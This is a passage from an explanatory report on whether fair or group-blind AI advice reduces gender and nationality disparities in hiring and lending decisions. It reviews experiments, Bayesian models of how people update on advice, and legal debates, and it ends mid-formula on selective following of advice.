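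A direct test gave this explanation little support. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some could also see the formula behind them, which used either two or eight features. People shown the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions significantly more. In some of the experiments, people who could see a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them from unusual apartments. Peng and colleagues' participants had no such detail, so this kind of distraction would not explain the similar-looking bag-of-words result.

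Perhaps the bag-of-words model's mistakes were more convincing than the other model's. A model that adds up telling words might wrongly pick a physician whose biography mentions surgery in several different ways, and a hurried participant could easily agree. Peng and colleagues compared the decisions of unaided participants with those of each model and found that they matched about 56% of the time for both. This rules out a large overall resemblance, but it does not show whether people found the two models' mistakes equally plausible once they saw them as recommendations.

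*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) came closest to isolating the role of explanations. Its participants also had to tell professors from teachers, and all saw the same recommendations, whose errors followed gender stereotypes. When highlighting suggested that the model relied on gendered words, participants overrode more of its stereotypical recommendations, both right and wrong, and the gender gap in errors shrank. The gap grew when the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job. Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. How people perceive a model can therefore change a disparity even when its advice stays the same, but this does not show that perceptions of interpretability caused the difference in 2019.

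### What the trade-off between accuracy and bias amounts to

Peng and colleagues present the choice between the two models as a trade-off between more accurate decisions and less biased ones. On average, participants found 5.8 percentage points more of the right people with the bag-of-words model than with the network, or about one extra correct choice for every four slates.

The extra accuracy did not always benefit women and men equally. The rates for each can be calculated from the published accuracy and gap for each task. In the surgeon task, participants without advice found 58% of the qualified women and 64% of the qualified men. They found about 67% of the women and 70% of the men with the network's help, and about 66% and 82% with the bag-of-words model's help. The gap was much larger with the bag-of-words model, almost entirely because men gained more. Qualified women did about equally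 well with either model, and better than with no advice.

For paralegals, the share of qualified men that participants found fell from about 67% with the network to 63% with the bag-of-words model, while the share of qualified women they found rose from 70% to 78%. For attorneys and professors, decisions were more accurate with the bag-of-words model, and the gap was 3 points in men's favour with either model.

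The network was more accurate on average than the bag-of-words model, but participants lost most of that advantage by ignoring its advice. Their lower accuracy with the network was therefore not a result of its fairness. If they had adopted 55% of its advice, as they did with the bag-of-words model, averaging predicts that they would have found about 73% of the right people, slightly more than they found with the bag-of-words model. But they would also have taken on more of the network's gender gaps, including its 9-point gap in favour of female physicians. Without advice, participants had almost no gap for physicians.

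Peng and colleagues advise against choosing an opaque model as a shortcut to fairer decisions, and suggest looking for direct methods, such as asking people to justify their choices. For paralegals, their network seems to have reduced the gender gap even though it preferred the same group as the participants. Nobody has shown why, so an employer also could not count on a similar network to reduce a recruiter's gap.

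## Does fair advice change what professional recruiters and lenders decide?

Peng and colleagues' participants were crowd workers, who may never have hired anyone. Two other experiments mostly tested people whose jobs involve hiring or lending. In one, bankers and human-resources staff chose between applicants with advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality. In the other, technology workers scored applicants for a real job, and some of them also saw an AI's score. A gender gap seemed to shrink in both experiments, but German professionals' preference for German over Italian applicants did not.

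### Choosing between two applicants

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the first experiment in the summer of 2023 (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). In it, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Half worked in human resources and decided whom to hire, while the rest worked in banking and decided whom to lend to.

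The applicants were 528 real residents of the two countries. Earlier that year, they had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They had also decided how much they would repay a lender whose 100 points had grown to 300. The professionals saw six facts about each applicant: gender, nationality, age, education, income and an "interview" score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence.

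The professionals' pay depended on whom they chose. Recruiters earned 4 points for each sum their hire had solved correctly, minus a 100-point wage paid to the applicant. Lenders earned whatever the borrower repaid. Each professional received the earnings from one chosen applicant, converted at €4.30 per 100 points. These payments averaged €6.00 in hiring and €4.40 in lending, so picking a weaker applicant because of gender or nationality could cost a professional money, though not much.

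About a third of the professionals chose without AI, a third had a "fair" AI and a third had a "generic" one. The researchers trained both kinds on the applicants' own results, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. The generic models used all six facts. The fair ones were group-blind, meaning that they left out gender and nationality. The researchers chose this approach because an attempt to balance the training data for both at once had not worked well enough. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from about 91% to 85%.

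Before choosing, the professionals said how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then saw their answers in a table, and those with an AI saw its preferences in the same layout. The generic hiring model gave gender high importance and favored men, and gave nationality low importance and favored Germans. The fair model's table marked both as irrelevant. For each pair of applicants, the screen then showed grades from "− −" to "+ +" for their characteristics and an overall grade for each applicant.

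The instructions warned users of the generic AI that its grades included the effect of gender and nationality, so relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Users of the fair AI were told that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate.

### What changed with the AI's advice

Without AI, professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, a gap of roughly eight points in women's favour. The table gives this and the other main results. Its percentages come from the regression coefficients that Gaudeul and colleagues published for unaided choices. They present the results with AI in charts and words, and the table also describes those results in words.

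| Pair of applicants | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman and man | Woman chosen 54% of the time | Gap disappears | Choices shift towards men |
| Italian and German | Italian chosen 47% of the time (not significant) | No clear change | Italians chosen less often |
| Italian and German, German professionals only | Italian chosen 44% of the time | No change | Gap grows |

The fair AI reduced a gender gap that disadvantaged men. The Commission's news summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but does not mention that the bias was against men.

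Published accounts of the generic AI's effect differ. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper by the same team, reports that the generic AI turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The results section of the full report describes a smaller gap with either AI, and a reversal only among male professionals.

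The evidence that the fair AI closed the gender gap is also weaker than it sounds. The unaided gap is only moderately significant, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. If the estimate with the fair AI is about as precise, even a fall to zero would not be statistically significant at the 5% level, for the same reason as in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

Averaging cannot explain a fall to zero either, because the professionals hardly used the advice. When the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That implies an adoption rate of at most about 0.10, which would remove less than one point of an eight-point gap. If the change was real, the display may have caused it. Users of the fair AI had just seen a table that marked gender as irrelevant, in the same layout as their own preferences,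 and some may have stopped taking gender into account. But the table also marked nationality as irrelevant, and German professionals still took that into account.

Professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues followed the fair AI and the generic one equally and rated them as equally fair, although they had been told in the instructions which one might lead them to discriminate. The researchers had expected them to follow the fair AI more. How much the professionals said they had relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it.

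They also had little financial reason to follow the fair AI. In hiring, the applicants they chose had solved 60 sums on average, and those the fair AI recommended had solved 61, a difference worth about 22 cents. Following the generic AI every time would have earned a recruiter about 84 cents more. In both occupations, professionals without AI did no better than picking applicants at random, and having an AI did not improve their results.

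### Why the preference for Germans remained

Across all the professionals, there was no significant nationality gap for the fair AI to correct, but the two countries differed. German professionals chose Italians 44% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 51% for Italian professionals, so only the Germans had a gap to remove.

The stated preferences show a similar split. Overall, 60% of the professionals said they preferred German applicants, but Germans and Italians each tended to prefer their own nationality. The correlation between being Italian and preferring Italians was 0.77, compared with 0.34 between being a woman and preferring women. Professionals also rated gender as the least important of the six characteristics. Although 51% said they preferred men, the professionals chose women more often. Such a weak gender preference may be easier to change than a preference for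 one's own nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues also found that people's own preferences mattered about as much with the fair AI's advice as without it. In both cases, the more strongly someone had said they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them. This relationship was not consistently stronger with the advice, so the experiment did not support the worry that accurate group-blind advice helps biased people discriminate more precisely.

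Interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment suggest why some professionals saw nothing to correct. The interviewees tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One German banker found a discriminatory recommendation understandable from a statistical point of view, and said of lending, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Someone who thinks nationality helps predict repayment has little reason to ignore it just because a model does. The interviewees also thought they judged individual cases better than an AI could, and doubted that it could rate an interview. These views are consistent with the low adoption rate, but interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show why the other 1,400 or so participants decided as they did.

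### Scoring applicants for a real job

The second experiment found a bias against women, and its participants used the AI much more. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a web-developer job in the United States in 2021 and had applicants type answers to five interview questions. A commercial AI tool scored the answers out of 100. Women averaged 32 and men 30, a difference small enough to be chance, so the tool was fair in the sense of giving women and men similar average scores. The researchers had no measure of the applicants' web-development ability, so they could not determine whether the tool, or anyone else, picked the right people.

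They then recruited 507 people who worked in technology, 84% of whom were or had been involved in hiring. Each evaluator read the interview answers and short profiles of two women and two men, and scored from 0 to 100 how well each would do the job. Evaluators earned $20 whatever they decided, but knew their scores would help determine who went forward. Some saw each applicant's first name, some saw no name, and some saw the name and the AI's score. Nobody told them whether the tool was biased.

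Evaluators who saw only names gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. The next table compares the gaps after adjusting for the applicants' backgrounds and AI scores. As before, a positive gap favours women.

| What evaluators saw | Gap in average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First name | −3.0 | 1.2 |
| No name | +2.1 | 1.9 |
| First name and AI score | −0.4 | 1.7 |

The gap of three points out of 100 was concentrated among the highest scores, where employers look for people to interview. With names alone, men were 7.7 percentage points more likely than women to receive a score in the top tenth. With the AI's score as well, the difference was about 3 percentage points and no longer significant.

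Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI's score removed the gap, but as in Peng and colleagues' experiment, the change is less certain than that suggests. In a direct comparison, the average gap was about two points smaller with the AI's score, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The evidence is better at the 90th percentile, the score below which 90% of evaluations fall, where the gap changed by 6.6 points in women's favour (p = 0.02).

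The average result does fit the averaging formula well. Evaluators' scores averaged 73 without the AI's score and 56 with it, while the AI's own scores averaged 31. Evaluators thus moved about 40% of the way towards the AI, almost exactly the average weight of advice that Bailey and colleagues found. At that weight, combining a 2.9-point gap in men's favour with the AI's 2-point gap in women's favour should leave a gap of about 0.9 points in men's favour. The observed gap was 1.1 points before adjustment. With this much sampling error, the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that ordinary averaging is enough to explain the change.

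Only 8% of evaluators' scores were within five points of the AI's, so they were not simply copying the tool. Their initial leaning also still had some effect, since they were six percentage points more likely to score below the AI's figure for women than for men.

The gap changed most among the roughly 40% of evaluators who believed that men are better at web development than women. With names alone, they scored women 5.6 points lower than men. With the AI's score, the gap was 0.6 points, and the change itself is statistically significant for this group. Evaluators without that belief had a gap of about 1.5 points with or without the score. This pattern is consistent with the score correcting a mistaken belief about ability. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they asked about the belief after the scoring, so seeing the AI's scores could have affected the answers.

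### The company behind the tool

The paper calls the tool's maker a leading international company but doesn't name it, and acknowledges funding from the Australian Research Council. Sapia.ai, a recruitment-software company, presents the findings as evidence about its own product in *Sapia.ai's AI significantly reduces the gender gap in traditionally male dominated workplaces*.

Another of its pages, *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*, credits the two experiments together with a 36% reduction in the gender gap. In the paper, that figure comes from an earlier stage that did not involve evaluators. Women became more likely to finish their applications, and men less likely, when they expected an AI to assess them instead of a hiring team. The page also says that evaluators chose equal numbers of women and men, but they gave each applicant a score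 instead of choosing among them.

Even the effect on applicants may not hold elsewhere. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people were less willing to apply when a language model was involved in assessing them. When the model alone assessed them, application rates fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. If fewer women apply, an employer could hire fewer of them even if its recruiters have become fairer.

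### Showing a score or hiding the name

The evidence that hiding names narrowed the average gap is stronger than the evidence that the AI's score did. The gap was 3.9 points worse for women when evaluators saw names, a statistically significant difference. Men's scores were similar in both conditions, while women's were lower with names. However, evaluators who saw no names may have assumed that nearly every applicant was a man, so the comparison cannot show whether seeing a woman's name lowered her score or assuming she was a man had raised it.

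Hiding the name also has the advantage of not depending on evaluators following advice, because they cannot act on a gender they do not know. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the fair model could not use nationality, but the professionals could still see it. If the researchers had hidden it, German professionals could not have favoured Germans directly.

Hiding applicants' gender also has limits. Like a group-blind model, an evaluator who does not know an applicant's gender can still penalise career breaks. Avery and colleagues note that earlier studies of removing gender from CVs had mixed results. Hiding gender is also impractical once a recruiter meets the applicant, but an employer can still give the recruiter a score at that stage. Combining scores with hidden names may work better than using either alone, but none of the evaluators had both.

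### Why the two experiments differ

The form of the advice probably explains part of the difference. The technology workers gave scores out of 100 and saw the AI's score on the same scale, so they could easily move part of the way towards it. The bankers and recruiters had to choose between two applicants. Someone whose opinion shifts slightly towards the AI's will usually still pick the same applicant, and this alone could make adoption look much lower.

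Gender and nationality were also more prominent in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where they were two of only six facts about each applicant. The professionals had just said which gender and nationality they preferred, which may have made them more determined to act on those preferences. The technology workers read pages of interview answers, with only a first name to suggest gender.

Whether fair advice changes a decision may depend mostly on why the person prefers one group. A score that rates women and men equally can inform a technology worker who underestimates women's ability, but a similar score for Germans and Italians gives a German who simply wants to hire Germans no reason to change their mind. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the German professionals' preference may have rested partly on a belief about Italians. When asked to compare the honesty, hard work,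 reliability and performance of Germans and Italians, they rated Italians slightly lower than the Italian professionals did.

The stakes are unlikely to explain why the technology workers made more use of the advice. They earned the same whatever they decided, while the bankers and recruiters could earn a little more by choosing well. The technology workers' scores did, however, affect who might get a real job. Nobody in either experiment chose a colleague they would have to work with or lent their employer's money, so both experiments may be poor guides to how much weight a recruiter gives an AI at work.

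### Field evidence from 2026

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment that compares recruiters with an AI but does not test them working together. The experiment, run with a major recruitment platform, advertised three kinds of technology job and drew more than 3,000 applicants. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI's scores than in those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. The AI's scores also predicted applicants' success in the labour market a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did.

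These results make it harder to argue that an employer must give up quality to get a more diverse shortlist. But the study measured the recruiters' decisions and the AI's separately, and the recruiters never saw the AI's scores. If they had given those scores a weight of 0.40, as the technology workers did, a simple weighted average suggests that the share of women would rise by about four percentage points. The real change could be larger or smaller, because a shortlist depends on which candidates end up just above the cut-off.

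Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a study by Pisanelli (2022) in which automated CV screening reduced gender gaps in shortlisting by 43 percentage points. That study also does not show what recruiters do when they can overrule the software. No field study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared disparities in recruiters' decisions with and without AI advice, apart from the one at the Danish agency, where recruiters chose when to look at the model's suggestions.

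## Can a model that ignores group membership leave the disparity in place?

German professionals advised by a model that ignored nationality still preferred German applicants, but they followed the model so rarely that the result is a poor test of blind advice. Gillis and colleagues give a reason to expect the same outcome even from someone who takes the advice seriously. In the averaging formula, people blend the advice with their own opinion. In Gillis and colleagues' model, the person treats the advice as evidence and draws inferences from it. A group-blind prediction may contain no evidence about the difference between groups, in which case a mistaken belief about that difference persists.

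### Why one average cannot correct a belief about two groups

Suppose a recruiter has to estimate how candidates would score on a skills test. The recruiter believes that, among candidates with a certain CV, women average 70 points and men 60. In fact, women average 66 and men 64. The believed gap is 10 points in women's favour, and the true gap is 2.

A model has the test results of past candidates with the same CV, half of them women. A group-blind version reports the average of all the results, which should be about 65. A group-aware version reports the average for the candidate's own gender. The recruiter knows which version they are using. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and each candidate gets the score the recruiter now expects.

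The blind figure of 65 is the midpoint the recruiter expected, so they have no reason to change their estimates. If it had been 71, they would have concluded that candidates in general were better than they had thought. Giving the evidence five-sixths of the weight, they would have raised both estimates by 5, to 75 for women and 65 for men, and the gap would still be 10. Averages of 66 and 64, 70 and 60, and 60 and 70 all have the same midpoint, so the recruiter cannot tell from the midpoint which pair is right.

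Separate averages do reveal the difference. Write δ for the gap the recruiter believes in and Δ for the true gap. Let σ² be the variance of scores among people with the same CV and gender, τ² the variance of the recruiter's belief about each group's average (larger when they are less sure), and n the number of past results, half from each group. The expected gap after group-aware advice is

(σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²).

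If σ² = 100, τ² = 25 and n = 40, this is (100 × 10 + 20 × 25 × 2) / (100 + 20 × 25) = 2,000/600, or about 3.3 points. This is a weighted average of the believed gap of 10 and the true gap of 2, with five-sixths of the weight on the true gap. With 400 past results, the gap would fall to about 2.2, and with more results it would approach 2 rather than zero.

The averaging formula gives a different result for blind advice. A recruiter who blended 65 with their own estimate for each candidate, at the same weight, would arrive at about 65.8 for women and 64.2 for men, a gap of 1.7 points. That recruiter would be treating 65 as a judgement of the individual candidate, when it is an average over women and men. People who do not know how a model produced a score may well do this, which would make blind advice more effective than Gillis and colleagues predict. If so, telling recruiters that a model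 ignores gender could weaken the effect of its advice.

The example also assumes that the recruiter is equally unsure about women and men. Suppose instead that they feel certain that women average 70 and are unsure only about men. If a large blind sample averages 62, they will conclude that men average 54, and the gap will grow from 10 points to 16. If the sample averages 68, they will put men at 66, and the gap will shrink to 4.

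### When leaving out gender makes decisions less equal

The table uses the original numbers and adds what each model would do alone. The last column gives the average squared error minus the unavoidable 100, which arises because people with the same CV and gender still differ.

| Who estimates the score | Expected gap | Avoidable squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter without advice | 10 | 16.0 |
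| Recruiter with group-blind advice | 10 | 17.7 |
| Recruiter with group-aware advice | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Group-blind model alone | 0 | 3.5 |
| Group-aware model alone | 2 | 5.0 |

An auditor who inspected only the models would choose the blind one, because it has no gap and is slightly more accurate. But it is much worse as an adviser. It makes the recruiter a little less accurate, because the recruiter already had the midpoint right and the advice adds the sampling error in 40 results.

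On its own, the aware model is less accurate only because it has 20 results for each group. With more than 100 in total, it would be the more accurate model, and leaving out gender would shrink the gap but reduce accuracy. But Gillis and colleagues prove that when an adviser has enough data and the person exaggerates a real gap, leaving out the group makes the assisted decisions both less equal and less accurate.

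Their disparity-reversal theorem extends the example to other kinds of belief. It assumes that the person aims to be accurate and believes in a gap of at least δ, whatever the overall average. The true gap must be at least zero and smaller than δ, the model needs enough data on both groups, and technical conditions such as normally distributed errors must hold. Under these conditions, group-aware advice brings the gap below δ and blind advice leaves it at δ or higher, with a probability as close to one as desired.

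The theorem does not apply to beliefs that no data can change. Someone who gives zero probability to a gap as small as 2 points will never come to believe in one, however many results they see. In the formula, a recruiter who is certain of both groups' averages has τ² = 0, so the gap stays at 10.

### An experiment with maths scores

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea by asking 1,241 online participants to guess how well other people had done on a six-question maths test. They made 14,248 guesses, each based on a profile that gave the person's gender, age and education. According to the study's registration, participants earned more for accurate guesses.

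Participants also saw an average score from earlier test-takers, which covered everyone, people in the same age range, or people with the same age range and education. Each average either pooled women and men or separated them, which made six kinds of advice. The researchers registered a plan to assign 375 participants to each of the two conditions that used age range but not education, and 125 to each of the other four. They expected to detect an effect of six percentage points 90% of the time using the two larger conditions alone.

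Women had done better on the test than men. The pooled averages were the same for both, but participants who saw them guessed higher for men, once the researchers had weighted the profiles to match the population of test-takers. The separate averages were higher for women. When participants saw those, the difference between their guesses for women and men was indistinguishable from zero in all three versions.

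A second comparison makes it less clear that this is the predicted reversal. When Gillis and colleagues compared women and men of the same age and education, participants given pooled averages rated them about equally. These participants had misjudged how scores varied with age and education, and in particular had underestimated how well older women with degrees scored, but they had not rated women lower for being women. Separate averages led participants to rate women above otherwise similar men, which was accurate but created a gap on the measure that the theory uses. Because participants had no exaggerated belief to correct, the experiment is better evidence that people learn from group-specific averages than that such averages correct exaggerated beliefs.

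The gap in the weighted comparison also narrowed as the pooled averages accounted for age and then education. So blind advice can reduce a disparity that comes from misreading other facts in a file. If a recruiter undervalues part-time experience, and more women than men have it, a blind model that values it correctly could help women without containing any evidence about gender.

Gillis and colleagues labelled these results preliminary and incomplete, and they do not seem to have published a full report of the final results. In the abstract of a June 2025 talk, they describe a model that covers preferences as well as beliefs. They report that the experiment confirms that excluding protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness, but they give no figures.

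### Mistaken beliefs and preferences

Economists distinguish two sources of discrimination, which the CCC participants explain by what the decision-maker cares about. In taste-based discrimination, the decision-maker prefers one group. In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker is indifferent to the group itself but uses it to predict something else, such as performance. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) adds that this prediction may rest on a false belief. Fewer than 7% of the economics papers they reviewed had included that possibility in their analysis.

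Whether information can close a gap depends on what causes the gap. A second recruiter might correctly believe that women average 2 points more than men, but add 8 points to every woman's score because they prefer to hire women. Without advice, their gap is 10 points, the same as the first recruiter's. They already know what group-aware advice would show them, so the gap remains 10 points.

Bohren and colleagues separated the two sources in a hiring experiment without any AI. They had 577 online participants act as employers and offer wages to people who had answered 50 maths questions. Each profile gave the worker's gender, age and nationality (American or Indian), along with details such as a favourite film. An employer who hired a worker earned a cent for each correct answer. After 20 offers, the employers estimated each group's average score. They then saw the true averages and made 10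 more offers.

In the table, a positive number favours the first group. Scores are in correct answers and offers are in cents.

| Groups compared | Believed gap in scores | True gap in scores | Gap in offers before | Gap in offers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indians and Americans | +2.72 | −0.65 | +2.14 | +1.07 |
| Women and men | −1.89 | −3.32 | −1.05 | −1.69 |

Employers made lower offers to Americans and wrongly thought that Indians had done much better, when Americans had done slightly better. Telling employers the true averages halved the gap. An economist who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would have blamed the lower offers on prejudice. The same information widened the gap against women, because employers had underestimated how much lower women's scores were than men's. This increase is not significant at the 5% level in the simplest comparison, but it is after adjusting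 for workers' other characteristics and for differences between employers. Accurate information about groups seems to move a disparity towards the true difference, even when that makes the disparity larger.

All the employers received the information, so practice or a wish to please the researchers could explain some of the change. But the gap in favour of workers who preferred tea to coffee, an irrelevant trait, hardly changed, which makes a general effect of practice less likely. Bohren and colleagues did not ask the employers about their beliefs again, so the remaining nationality gap could reflect either the employers' preferences or incomplete learning.

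Information about individuals can also reduce the effect of a mistaken belief about groups. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a theoretical result by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg that discrimination caused by beliefs falls as information about a person's performance becomes more accurate, while discrimination caused by taste may not. Suppose the first recruiter, who expects 70 from women and 60 from men, thinks ability has a variance of 100 within each group. If candidates take a new test whose errors have a variance of 25, the recruiter's estimates for a woman and a man with the same result will differ by only 25/(25 + 100) × 10 = 2 points. The test ignores gender, but it adds evidence about the candidate, unlike a model that summarises a CV the recruiter has already read.

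Even this can backfire when decisions depend on a threshold. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) shows that more information is certain to narrow pay gaps only under strict conditions. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men are highly skilled, but an employer believes that only 20% of the men are. A skilled job is worth 100 if a highly skilled person does it and nothing otherwise, while a routine job is worth 40 whoever does it. Without further information, the employer gives women the skilled job, which has an expected value of 50, and men the routine job, which is worth 40. If pay equals expected value, the pay gap is 10.

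The employer then adds a test that classifies 70% of people correctly in both groups. Women who pass are worth 70 in the skilled job and women who fail move to the routine one, so women's average pay rises to 55. When a man passes, the employer's estimate of the chance that he is highly skilled rises only to 37%. That is too low for the skilled job, so every man still earns 40 and the gap grows to 15.

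These calculations assume that people use evidence as Bayes' rule requires. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) reports experiments in which evaluators sought and interpreted information in ways that exaggerated differences between groups. The paper attributes this to stereotyping by contrast, not hostility towards women. People who do this may keep more of a mistaken belief than Bayes' rule predicts.

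If a person's bias does not respond to evidence, making a fair model more accurate can widen the gap between groups. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) models a loan officer who adds a fixed penalty to the predicted default risk of minority applicants. Suppose the officer refuses anyone whose risk score exceeds 50 and adds 10 points for minority applicants. The table shows how often the officer would refuse two kinds of applicant if the prediction errors follow a normal distribution.

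| True risk score | Standard deviation of errors | Minority applicants refused | White applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 60% | 40% |
| 45 | 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 30 | 20 | 31% | 16% |
| 30 | 5 | 2% | 0% |

An inaccurate model sometimes underestimates the risk of a minority applicant with a true score of 45, which gets them approved. As the model improves, this happens less often, and the gap between groups at that score grows from 20 points to 68. For applicants well below the cut-off, better predictions shrink the gap because they make it clearer that applicants from both groups qualify. The overall effect depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off. Khan suggests that limiting the officer's discretion may be the remedy, since the model is not the source of the bias.

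A field experiment with teachers may test more directly whether disparities come from beliefs or from other causes. Carlana et al. (2026), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Gender Discrimination*, registered a study of the tracks that teachers recommend for students entering high school. They expect one intervention to help if teachers misjudge how individual students will perform. A second intervention shows teachers how the diversity of their recommendations compares with an algorithm's, and is meant for biases that teachers can correct once they see the overall pattern.

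### The dispute over group-aware advice

A group-aware model can give different scores to a woman and a man with identical files, solely because of their gender. In the example, it predicts 64 for the man and 66 for the woman. Many people regard that as discrimination, whatever its effect on the final decisions.

US lawyers call the underlying principle anticlassification, the idea that the law should not classify people by protected characteristics such as race. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, warned that courts might regard an algorithm that uses race to reduce bias as a kind of points system, and strike it down as "algorithmic affirmative action". The risk has grown since 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions*. Jason Bent had argued in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) that antidiscrimination law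 left room for race-aware algorithms as a form of affirmative action. An employer might, for example, use race in a promotion algorithm to offset the disparity that a race-blind version would produce. Bent acknowledged that it was unclear how courts would rule.

Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that this debate should start with whether a practice discriminates at all. Affirmative action doctrine imposes a heavy burden of justification only on practices that discriminate, and US law does not treat every race-conscious effort to reduce bias as discrimination. Kim also rejects the assumption that an algorithm is neutral until someone adds race to it. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives examples of how an algorithm that ignores race may still not be neutral, such as a lending model that penalises applicants from a high school whose pupils mostly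 belong to one racial group.

Kim's reply is easier to apply when designers use group data to check a model for bias than when the model gives each candidate a group-specific score. Group-specific scoring is close to statistical discrimination, even if its purpose is to correct a recruiter's larger error. The CCC participants noted that US law allows some statistical discrimination but requires the decision-maker to prove that decisions based only on other information would be statistically worse. An employer could use Gillis and colleagues' argument to support such a proof, but only if it can show that its recruiters hold the mistaken belief.

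Recent changes in US policy have reduced the legal pressure to correct disparities that blind models leave in place. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) describes President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using this form of liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed it from its fair-lending rule, effective July 21, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The firm adds that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the statute, which still prohibits racial discrimination in lending. For now, a US lender probably takes a greater legal risk with group-aware advice than with blind advice that leaves its loan officers'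 disparity intact.

The ethical objections do not depend on any country's law. One is that people deserve to be judged as individuals, not by the average of their group. The usual reply is that a recruiter who can see a candidate's gender may already be judging by a false group average. This reply supports group-aware advice only as a second-best option, because an employer who can hide gender from the recruiter does not need to correct the recruiter's beliefs about it.

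Another objection is that the formula moves decisions towards the gap in the records, which may itself be a product of discrimination. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that police officers are more likely to write down a lower speed for white drivers than for minority drivers, so a model trained on recorded speeds would exaggerate the difference. They also warn that publicising a gap could increase discrimination by drawing attention to it, even if the gap is smaller than people expected. Neither problem has a general solution, and both are reasons to test group-aware advice on actual decisions before relying on it.

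Economic theory offers some support for keeping group data available. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) study a designer who controls which inputs an algorithm may use while someone else chooses the algorithm. They prove that if the other inputs do not systematically favour one group, banning group identity is a mistake for every designer, whether the designer cares more about accuracy or fairness. Their result concerns the choice of an algorithm, not how a recruiter responds to its advice.

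An employer might avoid group-specific scores by keeping the model blind to gender and correcting recruiters' beliefs separately. Employers in a study by Bohren and colleagues changed their later offers after seeing the true group averages just once. Under this approach, a candidate's score would not depend on gender, but recruiters could still use the averages to treat women and men differently. It also would not stop a recruiter who knows the facts from favoring one group anyway.

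## What happens when people follow the same advice differently for different groups?

Even a fair model can widen a gap if people follow its advice more readily for one group than for another. This is called selective following, and it can also depend on what the model recommends. A recruiter who favours women might accept a recommendation to interview a woman but question the same recommendation about a man. If the model advises against an interview, the recruiter might accept that advice about a man but question it about a woman.

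### Adoption rates that differ by group

As before, let h be the share of a group that the recruiter selects without advice and m the share that the model recommends. Let p be the recruiter's adoption rate for favourable advice (to select someone) and q the rate for unfavourable advice. All four numbers can differ between groups. The overall adoption rate for a group is

a = mp + (1 − m)q,

and the assisted selection rate is

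(1 − a)h + mp.

The first term covers candidates the recruiter selects using their own judgment, and the second covers those they select because the model recommended them. The formula assumes that, within each group, the advice is unrelated to what the recruiter would have decided alone. If p and q are equal, it reduces to the earlier formula.

The table applies it to the recruiter who selects 60% of women and 40% of men without advice and now follows the model selectively.

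| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Selected without advice | 60% | 40% |
| Recommended by the model | 50% | 50% |
| Favourable advice adopted | 80% | 40% |
| Unfavourable advice adopted | 40% | 80% |
| All advice adopted | 60% | 60% |
| Selected with advice | 64% | 36% |

The women's rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 64%, and the men's is 0.4 × 40% + 0.5 × 40% = 36%. The gap grows from 20 points to 28, although the model recommends half of each group. If the recruiter had adopted 60% of every kind of advice, the gap would have shrunk to 8 points. An employer who checked only how often the recruiter followed the model would find the same rate for women and men, and might miss the problem.

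Milder selectivity weakens the correction without reversing it. When m and a are the same for both groups, the assisted gap is

(1 − a)H + m(p₁ − p₂),

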